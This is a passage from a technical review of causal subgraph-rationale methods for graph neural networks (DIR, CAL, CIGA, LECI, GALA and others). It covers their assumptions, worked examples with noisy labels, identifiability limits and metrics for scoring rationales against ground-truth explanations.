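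Under a second theorem, only one rule satisfies the principle, provided that "there exists one and only one" non-trivial subset C. The proof compares two rules that both take C as input and shows that the less accurate one has a higher objective value. It does not compare C with another candidate subgraph, such as the base. The theorem therefore assumes that exactly one suitable subgraph exists, and does not show that the objective would select it from several candidates.

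Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real graphs may contain several candidates, and they propose choosing the smallest. Finding it would require an exponential search in the worst case, so they fix the share of edges to keep in advance, at 25% for Spurious-Motif. They need this limit because the objective does not penalise extra edges. A motif with half a base attached can still have zero risk, as long as the classifier ignores the base.

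*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) addresses the case of several causes with a version of Spurious-Motif in which each graph has two label-determining structures attached to its base. Whichever one a model selects, the other becomes part of the complement. If DIR's extractor selected one of two houses in a graph, the other would go into the memory bank. DIR would later pair it with a cycle and label the pair "cycle", even though the pair contains complete evidence for both classes. The paper's method, PrunE, removes edges that it identifies as spurious rather than trying to select the causal ones directly. On every dataset tested, more than 90% of the edges it marked were spurious.

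Another limit, which Wu and colleagues point out, is that the memory bank holds only complements from the training set, so DIR cannot prepare a model for a star-shaped base that first appears in the test set. They suggest adding likely patterns from outside knowledge, perturbing the features of stored complements, or searching test graphs for rationales already seen in training.

### Variants of the swap

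DIR and three other methods from 2021 and 2022 established the approach, and SGR (2025) extends it. The five methods differ in what they select, how they join a rationale to a complement from another graph, and what else they train the complement to do.

| Method | Selects | Joins the two parts by | Further training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | edges | multiplying class scores | variance of the risks |
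| GREA | nodes | adding vectors | target size for the rationale |
| CAL | nodes and edges | adding vectors | complement should predict all classes equally |
| DisC | edges | recombining vectors | a branch that absorbs the bias |
| SGR | nodes | adding vectors | a separately trained shortcut model |

### GREA: adding vectors

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, treat the swap mainly as a way to get more training examples from small datasets. Their method, GREA, gives each node v a probability m(v) of belonging to the rationale. A second GNN computes a vector h(v) for each node, and GREA forms

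rationale vector = Σ m(v) h(v)
complement vector = Σ (1 − m(v)) h(v)

GREA replaces a complement by adding the rationale vector of graph i to the complement vector of graph j, and trains the classifier to output the label of graph i. It also trains the classifier on the rationale vector alone, the input it uses at test time. GREA has no variance term, but it uses a penalty to keep the average of m(v) near a chosen share.

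Adding vectors is fast and avoids having to decide where to attach a piece of one molecule to another. But the second GNN runs on the whole graph before the mask applies, so the rationale vector already contains information from the complement. In the carbon–carbon–oxygen chain from the introduction, the first carbon has the value 1 after two layers only because of the oxygen. A mask that keeps just that carbon still passes on the 1, and replacing the complement vector does not remove it. The classifier may therefore use information about the oxygen while the explanation shows a single carbon atom.

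Liu and colleagues consider the surrounding information an advantage. They found that DIR performed poorly on molecules and polymers, and blamed its edge selection for discarding each atom's context. Their ablation on oxygen permeability, a dataset of only 595 polymers, suggests a different explanation. It uses GCN, a standard GNN design, as the underlying network and measures performance by R², the share of the variation in permeability that the predictions account for.

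| | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.135 | 0.915 |
| GREA | 0.459 | 0.941 |

DIR with GREA's form of replacement still selects edges but nearly matches GREA, so lost context explains little of DIR's low score here. With GIN as the network, the same change raises DIR's score only from 0.501 to 0.743, compared with GREA's 0.930, so lost context could explain more of the low score in that case.

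These gains are weak evidence that replacement reduces reliance on shortcuts. Liu and colleagues split the polymer data at random, so the training and test sets come from the same distribution. The training set has about 357 polymers, so replacement may help simply because it adds variety and reduces overfitting.

### CAL: making the complement uninformative

CAL, short for Causal Attention Learning, starts from a different causal diagram. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, include the model's internal representation of the graph and let Y stand for its prediction, whereas in DIR's diagram Y is the true label. The shortcut part S lies on a path that connects the causal part C to the prediction without being an effect of C. To remove its influence they use a standard formula, the backdoor adjustment:

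P(Y | do(C)) = Σ P(Y | C, s) P(s), summed over all values s

The formula weights each s by how common it is overall, not by how often it accompanies C. Suppose a model gives the correct label to a house with 99% probability when the house is attached to a tree, but 60% when it is attached to a ladder or a wheel. In training data with b = 0.9, the average for houses is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 95%. Weighting the three bases equally lowers it to 73%, which shows how much the model depends on the tree.

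CAL's attention gives each node and each edge two scores that sum to 1, one for the causal part and one for the complement. It then combines three losses:

- The causal part should predict the correct label.
- The complement should give every class the same probability.
- The sum of a causal vector and a randomly chosen complement vector should predict the label of the causal part.

The third loss approximates the backdoor adjustment. Sui and colleagues add vectors because swapping parts of molecules directly could break the rules about how many bonds an atom can form.

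DIR trains the complement's classifier to be as predictive as possible and keeps that classifier's loss from affecting the extractor. CAL's second loss instead pushes the complement's prediction toward uniform, and it does affect the attention scores. When the shortcut is strong, this loss conflicts with the correct split. A complement that consists of the base can then meet the uniform target only if its classifier ignores what the base reveals about the label. The attention can also meet the target by moving the base into the causal part, which CAL is meant to prevent.

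Sui and colleagues argue that the causal part will not grow to include the whole graph, because it shares more mutual information with the label than the whole graph does. Strictly, a part cannot share more mutual information with the label than the whole graph, because the whole graph contains all the information in the part. A smaller input can still be easier to learn from, but that is a claim about training rather than mutual information.

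An ablation of CAL added each causal vector to its own complement instead of a random one. Performance dropped severely, though it stayed above that of a plain GCN. The random pairing therefore contributes something beyond the extra losses. On synthetic data in which most houses sit on trees, the plain GCN mostly mistook other motifs on trees for houses, and with CAL these errors were much less concentrated. This is more direct evidence of reduced reliance on the base than a gain in overall accuracy, because the specific errors expected from the shortcut became rarer.

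### DisC and SGR: learning the shortcut on purpose

*Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (2022) addresses severely biased data. It points out that a single graph can't reveal which of its parts is causal. A house motif attached to a tree looks the same whether the house or the tree determines the label, and only a comparison across many graphs can distinguish the two cases. The method, DisC, trains one branch to learn the bias and another to learn the causal substructure. It then recombines their outputs into artificial examples in which the bias and the causal substructure are no longer correlated.

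SGR, from Yue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from shortcut*, gives the task of absorbing the bias to a separate model. They assume that a network learns shortcuts before it learns the real rule. In the first stage they train an ordinary GNN for only two to four passes over the data and then freeze it. In the second stage this shortcut model guides the split, through two terms in the loss:

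- SGR lowers the mutual information between the rationale's vector and the shortcut model's vector.
- It raises the mutual information between the complement's vector and the shortcut model's vector.

SGR then adds the rationale vector of one graph to the complement vector of another, as GREA does. It also penalises the mean and variance of the differences between the prediction from the rationale alone and those from the sums. Its rationale vector, like GREA's, comes from a GNN that has already processed the whole graph.

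To check their assumption, Yue and colleagues took 3,000 Spurious-Motif graphs with no link between motif and base and added 1,000 graphs with a cycle motif on a tree base. After two training passes, the loss was close to zero on the added graphs but still much higher on the balanced graphs. On a real molecular dataset, where nobody knows which examples are biased, SGR worked best with a shortcut model trained for about three passes and got worse with longer training. Both results fit the assumption, but the added graphs in the synthetic test were also by far the most common type, which would make them quick to learn even if the assumption were wrong.

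The first of the two terms also does harm when the split is correct. At b = 0.9 the motif and the base share 1.10 − 0.39 = 0.71 units of mutual information, out of a maximum of 1.10. A rationale vector that identifies the motif must therefore carry a good deal of information about the base, and driving the shared information to zero would damage it. Yue and colleagues give these terms a weight of only 0.01, which limits both the damage and the guidance the terms provide in training.

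The extra guidance seems to improve prediction. Yue and colleagues added it to four earlier methods, including DisC and CAL, and tested each with two GNN designs on five molecular datasets. The AUC for predicting the molecular property rose in all 40 comparisons, by 0.17 to 4.17 points. Many of the smaller gains are within the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gain in every comparison.

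SGR distinguishes the motif from the base by how quickly each is learned, whereas DIR relies on lower risk. If the causal part is easier to learn, SGR can remove it from the rationale. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise users to check first whether an ordinary rationale model loses accuracy on out-of-distribution data. That check needs data from a second environment, which the swapping methods were supposed to make unnecessary.

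### How later work revises the approach

Several later papers vary the complement in other ways. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* that adding vectors produces too little variety. Their method mixes complements from different graphs and joins the results to rationales as actual graphs. It therefore has to decide how to attach the two parts, which GREA and CAL had avoided, but the classifier sees a structure that could exist as a graph. *TopInG* (2025) replaces the stored complements with a distribution over summaries of their topology (how they are connected), which takes less storage and computation.

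Other recent work uses DIR as a starting point or a benchmark. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) lists DIR and DisC among its predecessors and bases its objective on redundant information, the information about the label that two sources share. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) still uses Spurious-Motif as its challenging test. It defines the task without intervention, following the information bottleneck, with a limit on the subgraph's size as an alternative. With clean labels, this definition favours the motif over the base, as DIR's objective does, because the motif predicts the label better.

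*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two cases that affect this reasoning. In the first, which DIR assumes, the causal part contains all the graph's information about the label. In the second, the spurious part adds information about the label, but the amount and direction of that information change between environments. In that case, a model trained in a single environment lowers its risk by including the spurious part, and swapping complements within that environment's data supplies no new labels to correct it.

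## Learning across environments, and when the causal subgraph can be recovered

Training data from a single environment cannot show which of two predictive subgraphs will stay predictive elsewhere, but data from several environments can help. The invariance principle states the requirement for a rationale R:

P(Y | R, E = e) is the same for every environment e

Some rationales meet this requirement without being useful. For example, a single edge that occurs in every graph meets it if each class is equally common in every environment. Invariant methods therefore look for the most informative rationale that meets the requirement.

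### An example with noisy labels

A two-class version of Spurious-Motif shows why the requirement matters. Each graph contains a house or a cycle motif, and 20% of the labels are wrong, so the motif matches the label in 80% of the graphs. Graphs labeled "house" usually have a tree base, and those labeled "cycle" usually have a ladder base. This pairing holds in 95% of the graphs from environment A and 85% of those from environment B, or 90% overall when the environments contribute equal numbers of graphs. Given the label, whether the motif matches it is independent of whether the base does.

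| Rationale | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Base | 95% | 85% | 0.33 |
| Both | 95% | 85% | 0.25 |

Minimising training risk selects the base over the motif. Without a size limit, it selects both, and the resulting model follows the base whenever the two disagree. In a new environment that pairs bases and labels at random, that model would be right half the time, while a model that used the motif would still be right 80% of the time.

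A base this predictive requires a particular relation between C, S and Y. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, distinguish two possibilities (leaving out noise terms):

- Fully informative invariant features (FIIF): Y = f(C) and S = g(C, E)
- Partially informative invariant features (PIIF): Y = f(C) and S = g(Y, E)

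Under FIIF, the base does not depend on the label noise. If the base matches the motif with probability q, it agrees with the label with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which cannot exceed 80%. Agreement of 90% is possible under PIIF because the base depends on the label itself, including its errors. This could happen if curators chose which molecular skeletons to keep in a dataset partly based on the recorded test results.

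### Penalising differences between environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment, so the practical version uses a penalty. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives the loss as

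Σ [R_e(h) + λ ‖∇_t R_e(t·h)‖²], summed over environments e, with the gradient taken at t = 1

R_e(h) is the average loss of model h in environment e, and t multiplies the model's output scores. A non-zero gradient means that scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment, so the classifier is not optimal there.

In the example, a model that uses the base learns from the pooled data to assign 90% probability to the label the base indicates. This probability is too low in A and too high in B, so the gradients are −0.11 in A and +0.11 in B. A model that uses the motif and assigns 80% probability to the label it indicates has a gradient of zero in both. Summed over the two environments, the base model has a loss of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.024, and the motif model has a loss of 1.00 and no penalty. The motif model therefore has the lower IRM objective once λ exceeds about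 14.5.

Variance penalties compare the environments with each other. DIR penalises the variance of the risks, with each inserted complement as an environment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, penalise the variance of the gradients:

mean of R_e + λ trace(Var(∇_θ R_e))

where θ contains all the model's weights and the trace adds up the variances of the gradient's entries. Either penalty would count against the base here. Its loss is 0.22 in A and 0.43 in B, while the motif's is 0.50 in both.

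These penalties have known weaknesses. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that the IRM penalty cannot distinguish between models that reach zero training loss. A GNN that memorises the noisy labels is therefore not penalised. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the guarantee for linear classifiers requires more training environments than spurious correlations, and the penalty can be close to zero even when the predictions are not invariant. The division into environments also has to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues point out that dividing the data randomly just produces ordinary mini-batches, since every group contains the same mixture.

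### A predictor that knows the environment

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) tests for invariance more directly, in a method for text called INVRAT. It rewrites the requirement in terms of entropy:

Y ⊥ E | R is equivalent to H(Y | R, E) = H(Y | R)

INVRAT trains a generator, which selects a rationale, and two predictors, which use it to predict the label. One predictor receives only the rationale, and the other also receives the environment. Each minimises its own cross-entropy, so their lowest possible losses are H(Y | R) and H(Y | R, E). If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the rationale's relation to the label must differ between environments. The invariance constraint therefore requires the generator to select a rationale for which the two losses are equal.

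In the example, both predictors have a loss of 0.50 when the rationale is the motif. When it is the base, the loss is 0.325 for the predictor without the environment as input and 0.311 for the one with it. This gap of 0.014 shows that the base is a shortcut, but it is small compared with the 0.175 by which the base lowers the loss relative to the motif. The constraint therefore needs a large weight, and the two losses need to be estimated accurately.

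IRM and INVRAT both require each training example to be labeled with its environment. Many graph datasets lack these labels, and graph methods differ mainly in how they work without them.

### GIL: inferring environments from complements

Li and colleagues' method, Graph Invariant Learning (GIL), infers the environments while it learns the rationale. Its extractor selects edges as DIR's does, and a second GNN turns each complement into a vector. The k-means algorithm then groups nearby vectors into two to four clusters, which GIL treats as environments in the gradient-variance loss above. The prediction loss favours informative rationales, and the variance term penalises rationales whose loss gradients differ between clusters.

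Li and colleagues assume that some invariant subgraph determines the label up to independent noise. They prove that, of all invariant subgraphs, this one has the highest mutual information with the label. They also prove that predicting from it gives the lowest worst-case risk over all environments. One condition of the second theorem is that the invariant subgraph be independent of its complement. In the Spurious-Motif training data at b = 0.9, the motif influences the choice of base, so the data do not meet this condition.

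Clustering also depends on the split that it is supposed to improve. If the extractor has put parts of the motif into the complement, the clusters partly reflect the motif. Even with a perfect split, clustering can give misleading results under PIIF. In the noisy-label example, the complements would then be trees and ladders, and k-means could separate them perfectly. Among graphs with a house motif, the label is "house" with probability 0.72/0.74 = 97% in the tree cluster and 0.08/0.26 = 31% in the ladder cluster. The true causal subgraph therefore appears unstable, although its relation to the label is the same in environments A and B. Each cluster contains only one kind of base, whereas each environment contains both. Under FIIF this problem does not arise, because grouping graphs by S does not change the relation between C and Y.

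Inferring environments from the complement has nevertheless become common. *Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) describes a series of methods that learn the environment labels and the invariant features jointly. In *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to graphs that change over time. They argue that a small number of clusters fits such data poorly because authors in a citation network move gradually from one field to another. Their model, DyCIL, uses the complement to fit a normal distribution to each node's environment, then samples as many environments from it as training needs.

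### CIGA: contrasting rationales with the same label

Chen and colleagues' method, CIGA, needs neither recorded nor inferred environments. Its starting point is that two graphs with the same causal factor should have similar causal subgraphs even if they come from different environments. Since the causal factor is unobserved, CIGA substitutes the label. The first version of the objective is

maximise I(R; Y), where R maximises I(R; R′ | Y) among rationales of size at most s

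R′ is the rationale of another graph with the same label. The first term makes the rationale predictive, the second makes rationales within a class similar, and the size limit keeps the extractor from returning the whole graph.

Taken literally, the second term is zero for every extractor, because two graphs drawn independently from the same class share no information beyond their label. In practice CIGA uses a contrastive loss. With h, h′ and h_i as the vectors of R, R′ and the rationales of M graphs with other labels, and φ as a similarity score, it maximises the average of

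ln [e^φ(h, h′) / (e^φ(h, h′) + Σ e^φ(h, h_i))]

This pulls rationale vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. In the original Spurious-Motif data at b = 0.9, two graphs labelled "house" always share a motif but share a base only about 82% of the time, so the contrast favours the motif.

The size limit s assumes that the causal subgraph has a known size. A second version, CIGAv2, replaces the limit with a reward for the complement:

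maximise I(R; Y) + I(complement; Y), subject to I(complement; Y) ≤ I(R; Y)

and the same condition on similarity within a class. Moving a predictive piece of the base from the rationale to the complement raises the complement's term without lowering the rationale's. The inequality is there to stop the causal subgraph from moving too. An uninformative piece of the base affects neither term, so nothing in this part of the objective forces it out of the rationale.

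Chen and colleagues prove that the solutions give the lowest worst-case risk under both FIIF and PIIF. The proof assumes that the maps that generate the graph and its causal subgraph are invertible and that the training environments contribute equal numbers of graphs. The data model behind it also includes the assumption

H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y)

which requires the causal part to vary no more within a class than the spurious part does. The noisy-label example violates this, with 0.50 for the motif and 0.33 for the base. Two graphs labelled "house" have the same motif with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and the same base with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The contrast therefore favours the base.

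### LECI: using recorded environments

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that environment labels are easier to get than other papers suggest, since simple rules can, for example, group molecules by skeleton or size. *Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* warns that such metadata may not match the true environments. Gui and colleagues accept that the labels may be inaccurate but found them useful in their experiments.

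Their method, LECI, adds two discriminators to an extractor and a classifier. One tries to predict the environment from the rationale, with loss L_E, and the other tries to predict the label from the complement, with loss L_L. The discriminators minimise these losses while the extractor works against them, minimising

L_inv − λ_E L_E − λ_L L_L

where L_inv is the classifier's cross-entropy. The environment term removes parts of the rationale that reveal the environment. The label term removes evidence about the label from the complement, and so moves any missing pieces of the causal subgraph into the rationale. CIGAv2, by contrast, rewards a complement that predicts the label. LECI can take the opposite approach because the environment term already counts against including the base.

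Each LECI term has a trivial solution by itself. Any fragment of the motif satisfies the environment term because it is independent of the environment, and an empty complement satisfies the label term because it contains no evidence about the label. An ablation on graphs whose size changed between training and test is consistent with this. Accuracy was 65% with neither term, 54% with the label term alone, 39% with the environment term alone and 71% with both.

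Gui and colleagues prove that the two terms together recover the causal subgraph exactly when the environment alone determines S. If S also depends on C or Y, the complement always contains some evidence about the label. The extractor then has to satisfy the environment condition first and make the complement as uninformative about the label as that condition allows.

The proof requires every part of S to be statistically associated with the environment. This fails in the noisy-label example, where trees and ladders each make up half of the graphs in both A and B, and only their agreement with the label changes. A discriminator given only the base therefore cannot tell the environments apart, so the base passes LECI's first test. The label term also favours the base, because choosing it leaves the motif in the complement, with 0.19 units of information about the label, while choosing the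 motif would leave the base, with 0.37.

LECI requires R ⊥ E, whereas INVRAT requires Y ⊥ E | R, and either condition can hold without the other. For example, if one laboratory tests more molecules with a certain functional group than another, the group's frequency depends on the environment even when its effect does not, so R can meet INVRAT's condition but not LECI's. Many papers state the general aim as R ⊥ E, including the CIGA paper and *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025), which applies it to a vector instead of a subgraph.

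### Measuring the stability of the subgraph itself

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* goes further in this direction and leaves the label out of the stability criterion. Its method, IDG, rests on the claim that the causal subgraph C has a more stable distribution than any alternative R:

d(P_e(C), P_e′(C)) < d(P_e(R), P_e′(R))

for two environments e and e′ and some measure d of the distance between distributions. Functional groups, for example, come from a limited set, while the rest of a molecule varies widely.

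The claim follows largely from the paper's assumption that changes of environment affect the non-causal part more than the causal part. It also cannot hold for every alternative subgraph. A single edge that occurs in every graph has no shift, so stability alone cannot identify a whole motif, and the prediction loss is also needed. In the noisy-label example, the motif and the base both have zero shift.

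Measuring the distance d would normally require environment labels, so IDG instead uses the norm, or length, of the vector that a GNN computes for the subgraph. In tests on three datasets, the average norm was lower on the shifted test set than on the training set. It also fell steadily as the researchers randomly rewired a larger share of the edges. The paper attributes these drops to the network's weights, which respond strongly to only a few directions in the training data. IDG therefore trains the extractor to select subgraphs with large norms. This assumes that a large norm implies a stable subgraph, but the experiments show only that a shift lowers the norm. A base that is common in training could also produce a large norm.

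PrunE removes spurious edges instead of selecting causal ones, but it still has to identify which edges are spurious. When labels are noisy, this is as hard as finding the motif.

### Why pooled data can be ambiguous

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* that, without further assumptions, no method can recover the causal subgraph from pooled data with no record of the environments. Their proof uses two-piece graphs, a simple family of PIIF data that includes the noisy-label example. The label takes two values with equal probability. The causal piece disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and the spurious piece disagrees with it with probability β, which varies between environments. If each environment is written as (α, β), the noisy-label example consists of (0.2, 0.05) and (0.2,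 0.15).

The argument proceeds as follows.

1. Mixing two environments (α, β₁) and (α, β₂) in equal amounts gives the same distribution as a single environment (α, (β₁ + β₂)/2). The example becomes (0.2, 0.1), and nothing in the pooled data reveals that there were two sources.
2. Generating new environments by swapping complements makes matters worse if the extractor has taken the base for the rationale. The new data are (0.5, 0.1), so the motif now predicts nothing and the base is as predictive as before.
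3. Suppose the spurious piece has the same relation to the label in all training environments. Then both pieces are invariant in the data, and even environment labels cannot distinguish them. Recovery therefore requires "variation sufficiency", meaning that the relation between S and Y must differ between at least two training environments.
4. Variation alone is not enough when the environment labels are missing. The environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) pool to (0.2, 0.2), in which the two pieces are equally predictive. A second process, with the roles of the pieces exchanged, produces exactly the same pooled data. An algorithm must give the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about one of them.

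Chen and colleagues exclude the tie in step 4 by adding a condition called "variation consistency", H(C | Y) ≠ H(S | Y) in every training environment. They explain that this requires the same piece to be more strongly correlated with the label in every environment. They argue that a molecule's functional group and its skeleton are unlikely to switch which one is more strongly related to the molecule's properties.

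The two conditions do not resolve the noisy-label example, however. Two different accounts of how the data arose fit it equally well:

| Agreement with the label | Motif in A | Motif in B | Base in A | Base in B | Motif, pooled | Base, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif is causal | 80% | 80% | 95% | 85% | 80% | 90% |
| Base is causal | 85% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

In each account, the spurious piece varies between environments and the base is the stronger predictor in both, so both conditions hold. Because the errors of the two pieces are independent given the label, each combination of motif, base and label has the same frequency in the pooled data under either account. The conditions rule out a tie but do not determine whether the stronger or the weaker piece is causal. CIGA resolves this by assuming that the stronger piece is causal, and DisC by assuming that the weaker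 one is.

With environment labels, we could resolve the ambiguity from the data. If we knew whether each graph came from A or B, we could compare the columns and see which piece kept the same relation to the graph's label in both.

### GALA: splitting the data by a shortcut model's errors

Chen and colleagues propose GALA, a remedy intended to work whichever piece is stronger. It first trains an assistant, an ordinary model that readily learns shortcuts. It then splits the training graphs into two groups, those whose labels the assistant predicts correctly and those whose labels it gets wrong. Finally, it trains the extractor with CIGA's contrastive loss, but the same-label graphs being compared must now come from different groups. The contrasting examples are graphs with different labels for which the assistant makes the same prediction.

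Suppose the assistant in the example learns to follow the base. Among graphs labelled "house", it classifies those with trees correctly and those with ladders incorrectly. A pair with one graph from each group never shares a base but shares a motif 68% of the time, so the contrast now selects the motif. In a three-class experiment with the same strengths of 0.8 and 0.9, GALA reached 76% accuracy, compared with 58% for CIGA.

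If the base is causal, the training data are the same, so the assistant and the division are too, and the same steps wrongly select the motif. GALA's recovery theorem avoids this contradiction by also assuming that the division separates graphs by their spurious subgraphs. Chen and colleagues argue that an assistant trained on data with a stronger causal part will learn both parts, but it cannot behave differently on identical data. Their experiments include two settings with a stronger motif and two with a stronger base, but no pair in which the two strengths are swapped.

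GALA thus works in the example if the easily learned pattern is the spurious one. Pooled data cannot confirm this, but a chemist may know it from other evidence, such as how a functional group reacts.

### When the labels belong to nodes

All of these methods assume that each graph splits into a causal subgraph and a complement. This assumption is harder to satisfy in node classification, where each node has its own label, because the nodes typically belong to one connected graph and each node's vector draws on its neighbours' vectors. A typical dataset is a citation network, in which the nodes are papers and the label is a paper's field.

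Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CGRL* that a single node's invariant subgraph is much harder to isolate in such a network. Some methods treat the node's ego-graph (the node and its surroundings) as the invariant subgraph. Lu and colleagues consider this too coarse, since the surroundings usually mix neighbours of the same class with neighbours of other classes. A citation may also be good evidence about one of the papers it links but misleading about the other, so no single division of the edges suits every node. Requiring invariance across the whole network can then suppress local structure that helps to distinguish nearby nodes.

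They also report unstable training. On Cora, a citation network, they trained models on nodes with many links and tested them on nodes with few. The mutual information between the learned vectors and the labels fluctuated throughout training, both for a standard GCN and for a causal method called CaNet. Without this shift in the number of links, it rose and settled. This shows that the learned relation is fragile under a shift, but not that the lack of a separable subgraph makes it fragile.

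Lu and colleagues' own method tries to divide each node's vector into a component shared within the class and a component that reflects interference from other classes. This may improve predictions, but it does not select a subgraph, so the user has no set of edges to inspect. DyCIL, also from 2026, keeps the subgraph for node-level predictions. It selects one set of causal edges for each point in time, and every node uses the part of that set around it. An edge is therefore causal for both of its end nodes or for neither, so Lu and colleagues' objection applies.

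## Scoring rationales against a known answer

The recovery theorems for CIGA, LECI and GALA rest on assumptions about how the data arose that the training data cannot confirm. Some datasets, however, come with a ground-truth rationale, a subgraph that someone knows or has declared to be the correct explanation, so researchers can compare a model's rationale with it edge by edge. How much they learn from the comparison depends partly on who supplied the ground truth and on what evidence.

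### Where the answers come from

| Dataset | Ground-truth rationale | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, Spurious-Motif | the planted motif | the rule that generated the labels |
| ShapeGGen | motifs near the node, and informative features | the settings of the generator |
| MNIST-75sp | the parts of the image that contain the digit | convention |
| MUTAG | chemical groups such as NO₂ | a correlation with mutagenicity, then a selection of molecules |
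| Benzene, Fluoride-Carbonyl, Alkane-Carbonyl, SynMol | the groups named in the labelling rule | the rule that generated the labels |
| ActsTrack, Tau3Mu | detector hits left by certain particles | a record of which particle left each hit |
| PLBind | amino acids at the binding site | the three-dimensional structure of the protein |

In BA-2Motifs and Spurious-Motif, the motif determines the label by construction, but a trained model may not use the motif to predict the label.

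Agarwal, Queen and colleagues built a generator, ShapeGGen, to get more variety than a handful of fixed datasets could offer (*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, 2022). It plants many copies of a motif in one large graph. In the basic version, the graph combines 1,200 small subgraphs, each built around a house motif. A node's class depends on whether one or two houses touch its immediate neighbourhood. The generator also gives every node 11 features, four correlated with the label and the rest noise. Its output includes the correct answer as sets of nodes, edges and features.

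Agarwal and colleagues' claim that ShapeGGen is free of redundant explanations seems too strong. For a three-layer GNN, the known explanation for a node includes every house within three edges of it, although the label depends only on houses that touch the node's immediate neighbours. A model could also classify some nodes correctly from the informative features alone, without using the houses.

Each node in an MNIST-75sp graph is a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. By convention, the correct rationale is the set of patches that contain part of the digit. But empty patches are informative too, because a gap on the left side distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A model that relies on this gap gets no credit for it, even though the evidence is sound.

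MUTAG's labels record whether each molecule causes mutations in a species of bacteria. Chemists had earlier identified toxicophores, groups of atoms that correlate with this effect. Agarwal and colleagues chose five of them and kept only the molecules whose labels matched the presence or absence of those groups, which left 1,768 of the original 4,337. These toxicophores now predict the label very well, but partly because of this filtering. The evidence that the groups cause mutations is still a correlation, which causal methods are supposed to improve on.

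Other chemical datasets avoid this problem by using a rule to set the label. In the Benzene dataset, for example, each of the 12,000 molecules is labeled by whether it contains a benzene ring. The answer is then certain, but the task is to detect a pattern in real molecules rather than predict a measured property.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, used four scientific datasets of point clouds, which are sets of points in space that become graphs when edges join nearby points. In ActsTrack, the task is to detect whether a Z boson decayed into two muons, and the answer is the set of detector hits those muons left. Tau3Mu concerns a decay of the tau particle into three muons, which is so rare that researchers must simulate it to get enough examples. In SynMol, a rule assigns the label based on two chemical groups.

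PLBind contains pairs of a protein and a small molecule, labelled by whether they bind strongly. The rationale counted as correct is the set of amino acids at the binding site. Since a weakly binding molecule also has a binding site, the annotation marks where the two interact but not what makes the binding strong.

### From a ranking to a score

Let A be the set of ground-truth edges and T(k) the k edges with the highest scores. The standard measures are

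- precision at k = |T(k) ∩ A| / k
- recall at k = |T(k) ∩ A| / |A|
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a graph has 40 edges, six of which form the motif. If the five top-ranked edges include two from the motif, precision is 2/5 = 0.40, recall is 2/6 = 0.33 and F1 is 0.36. Five edges drawn at random would include 0.75 motif edges on average, for an average precision of 0.15 and recall of 0.125. Even a perfect ranking cannot get a recall above 5/6 = 0.83, because five edges cannot cover a six-edge motif.

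Agarwal and colleagues instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of elements the two sets share by the number that appear in either set. The example above scores 2/9 = 0.22. If a graph has several valid answers, such as two benzene rings, they use the score for the best match.

On the basic ShapeGGen graph, random node selections scored 0.148 as explanations. SubgraphX, which searches for an important subgraph, scored 0.324, the best of eight post-hoc explainers. Three of the others scored worse than random selection, including GNNExplainer at 0.102.

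ROC-AUC, the measure in the GSAT experiments, needs no choice of k because it compares every motif edge with every edge outside the motif. Suppose a model scores every motif edge 0.52 and every other edge 0.51. All 204 pairs (6 motif edges × 34 other edges) are in the right order, so the AUC is a perfect 1. Yet a classifier that uses these scores as a soft mask receives a graph in which the base edges have almost the same weight as the motif edges. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how strongly the extractor separated the motif from the base.

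A large base can also inflate the score. Suppose the five highest-ranked edges all belong to the base, followed by the six motif edges and then the remaining base edges.

| | 40 edges | 131 edges |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Precision at 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where motif edges appear, and it approximates the area under the precision–recall curve. Adding base edges at the bottom of the ranking raises the ROC AUC, although the user still sees the same wrong edges at the top.

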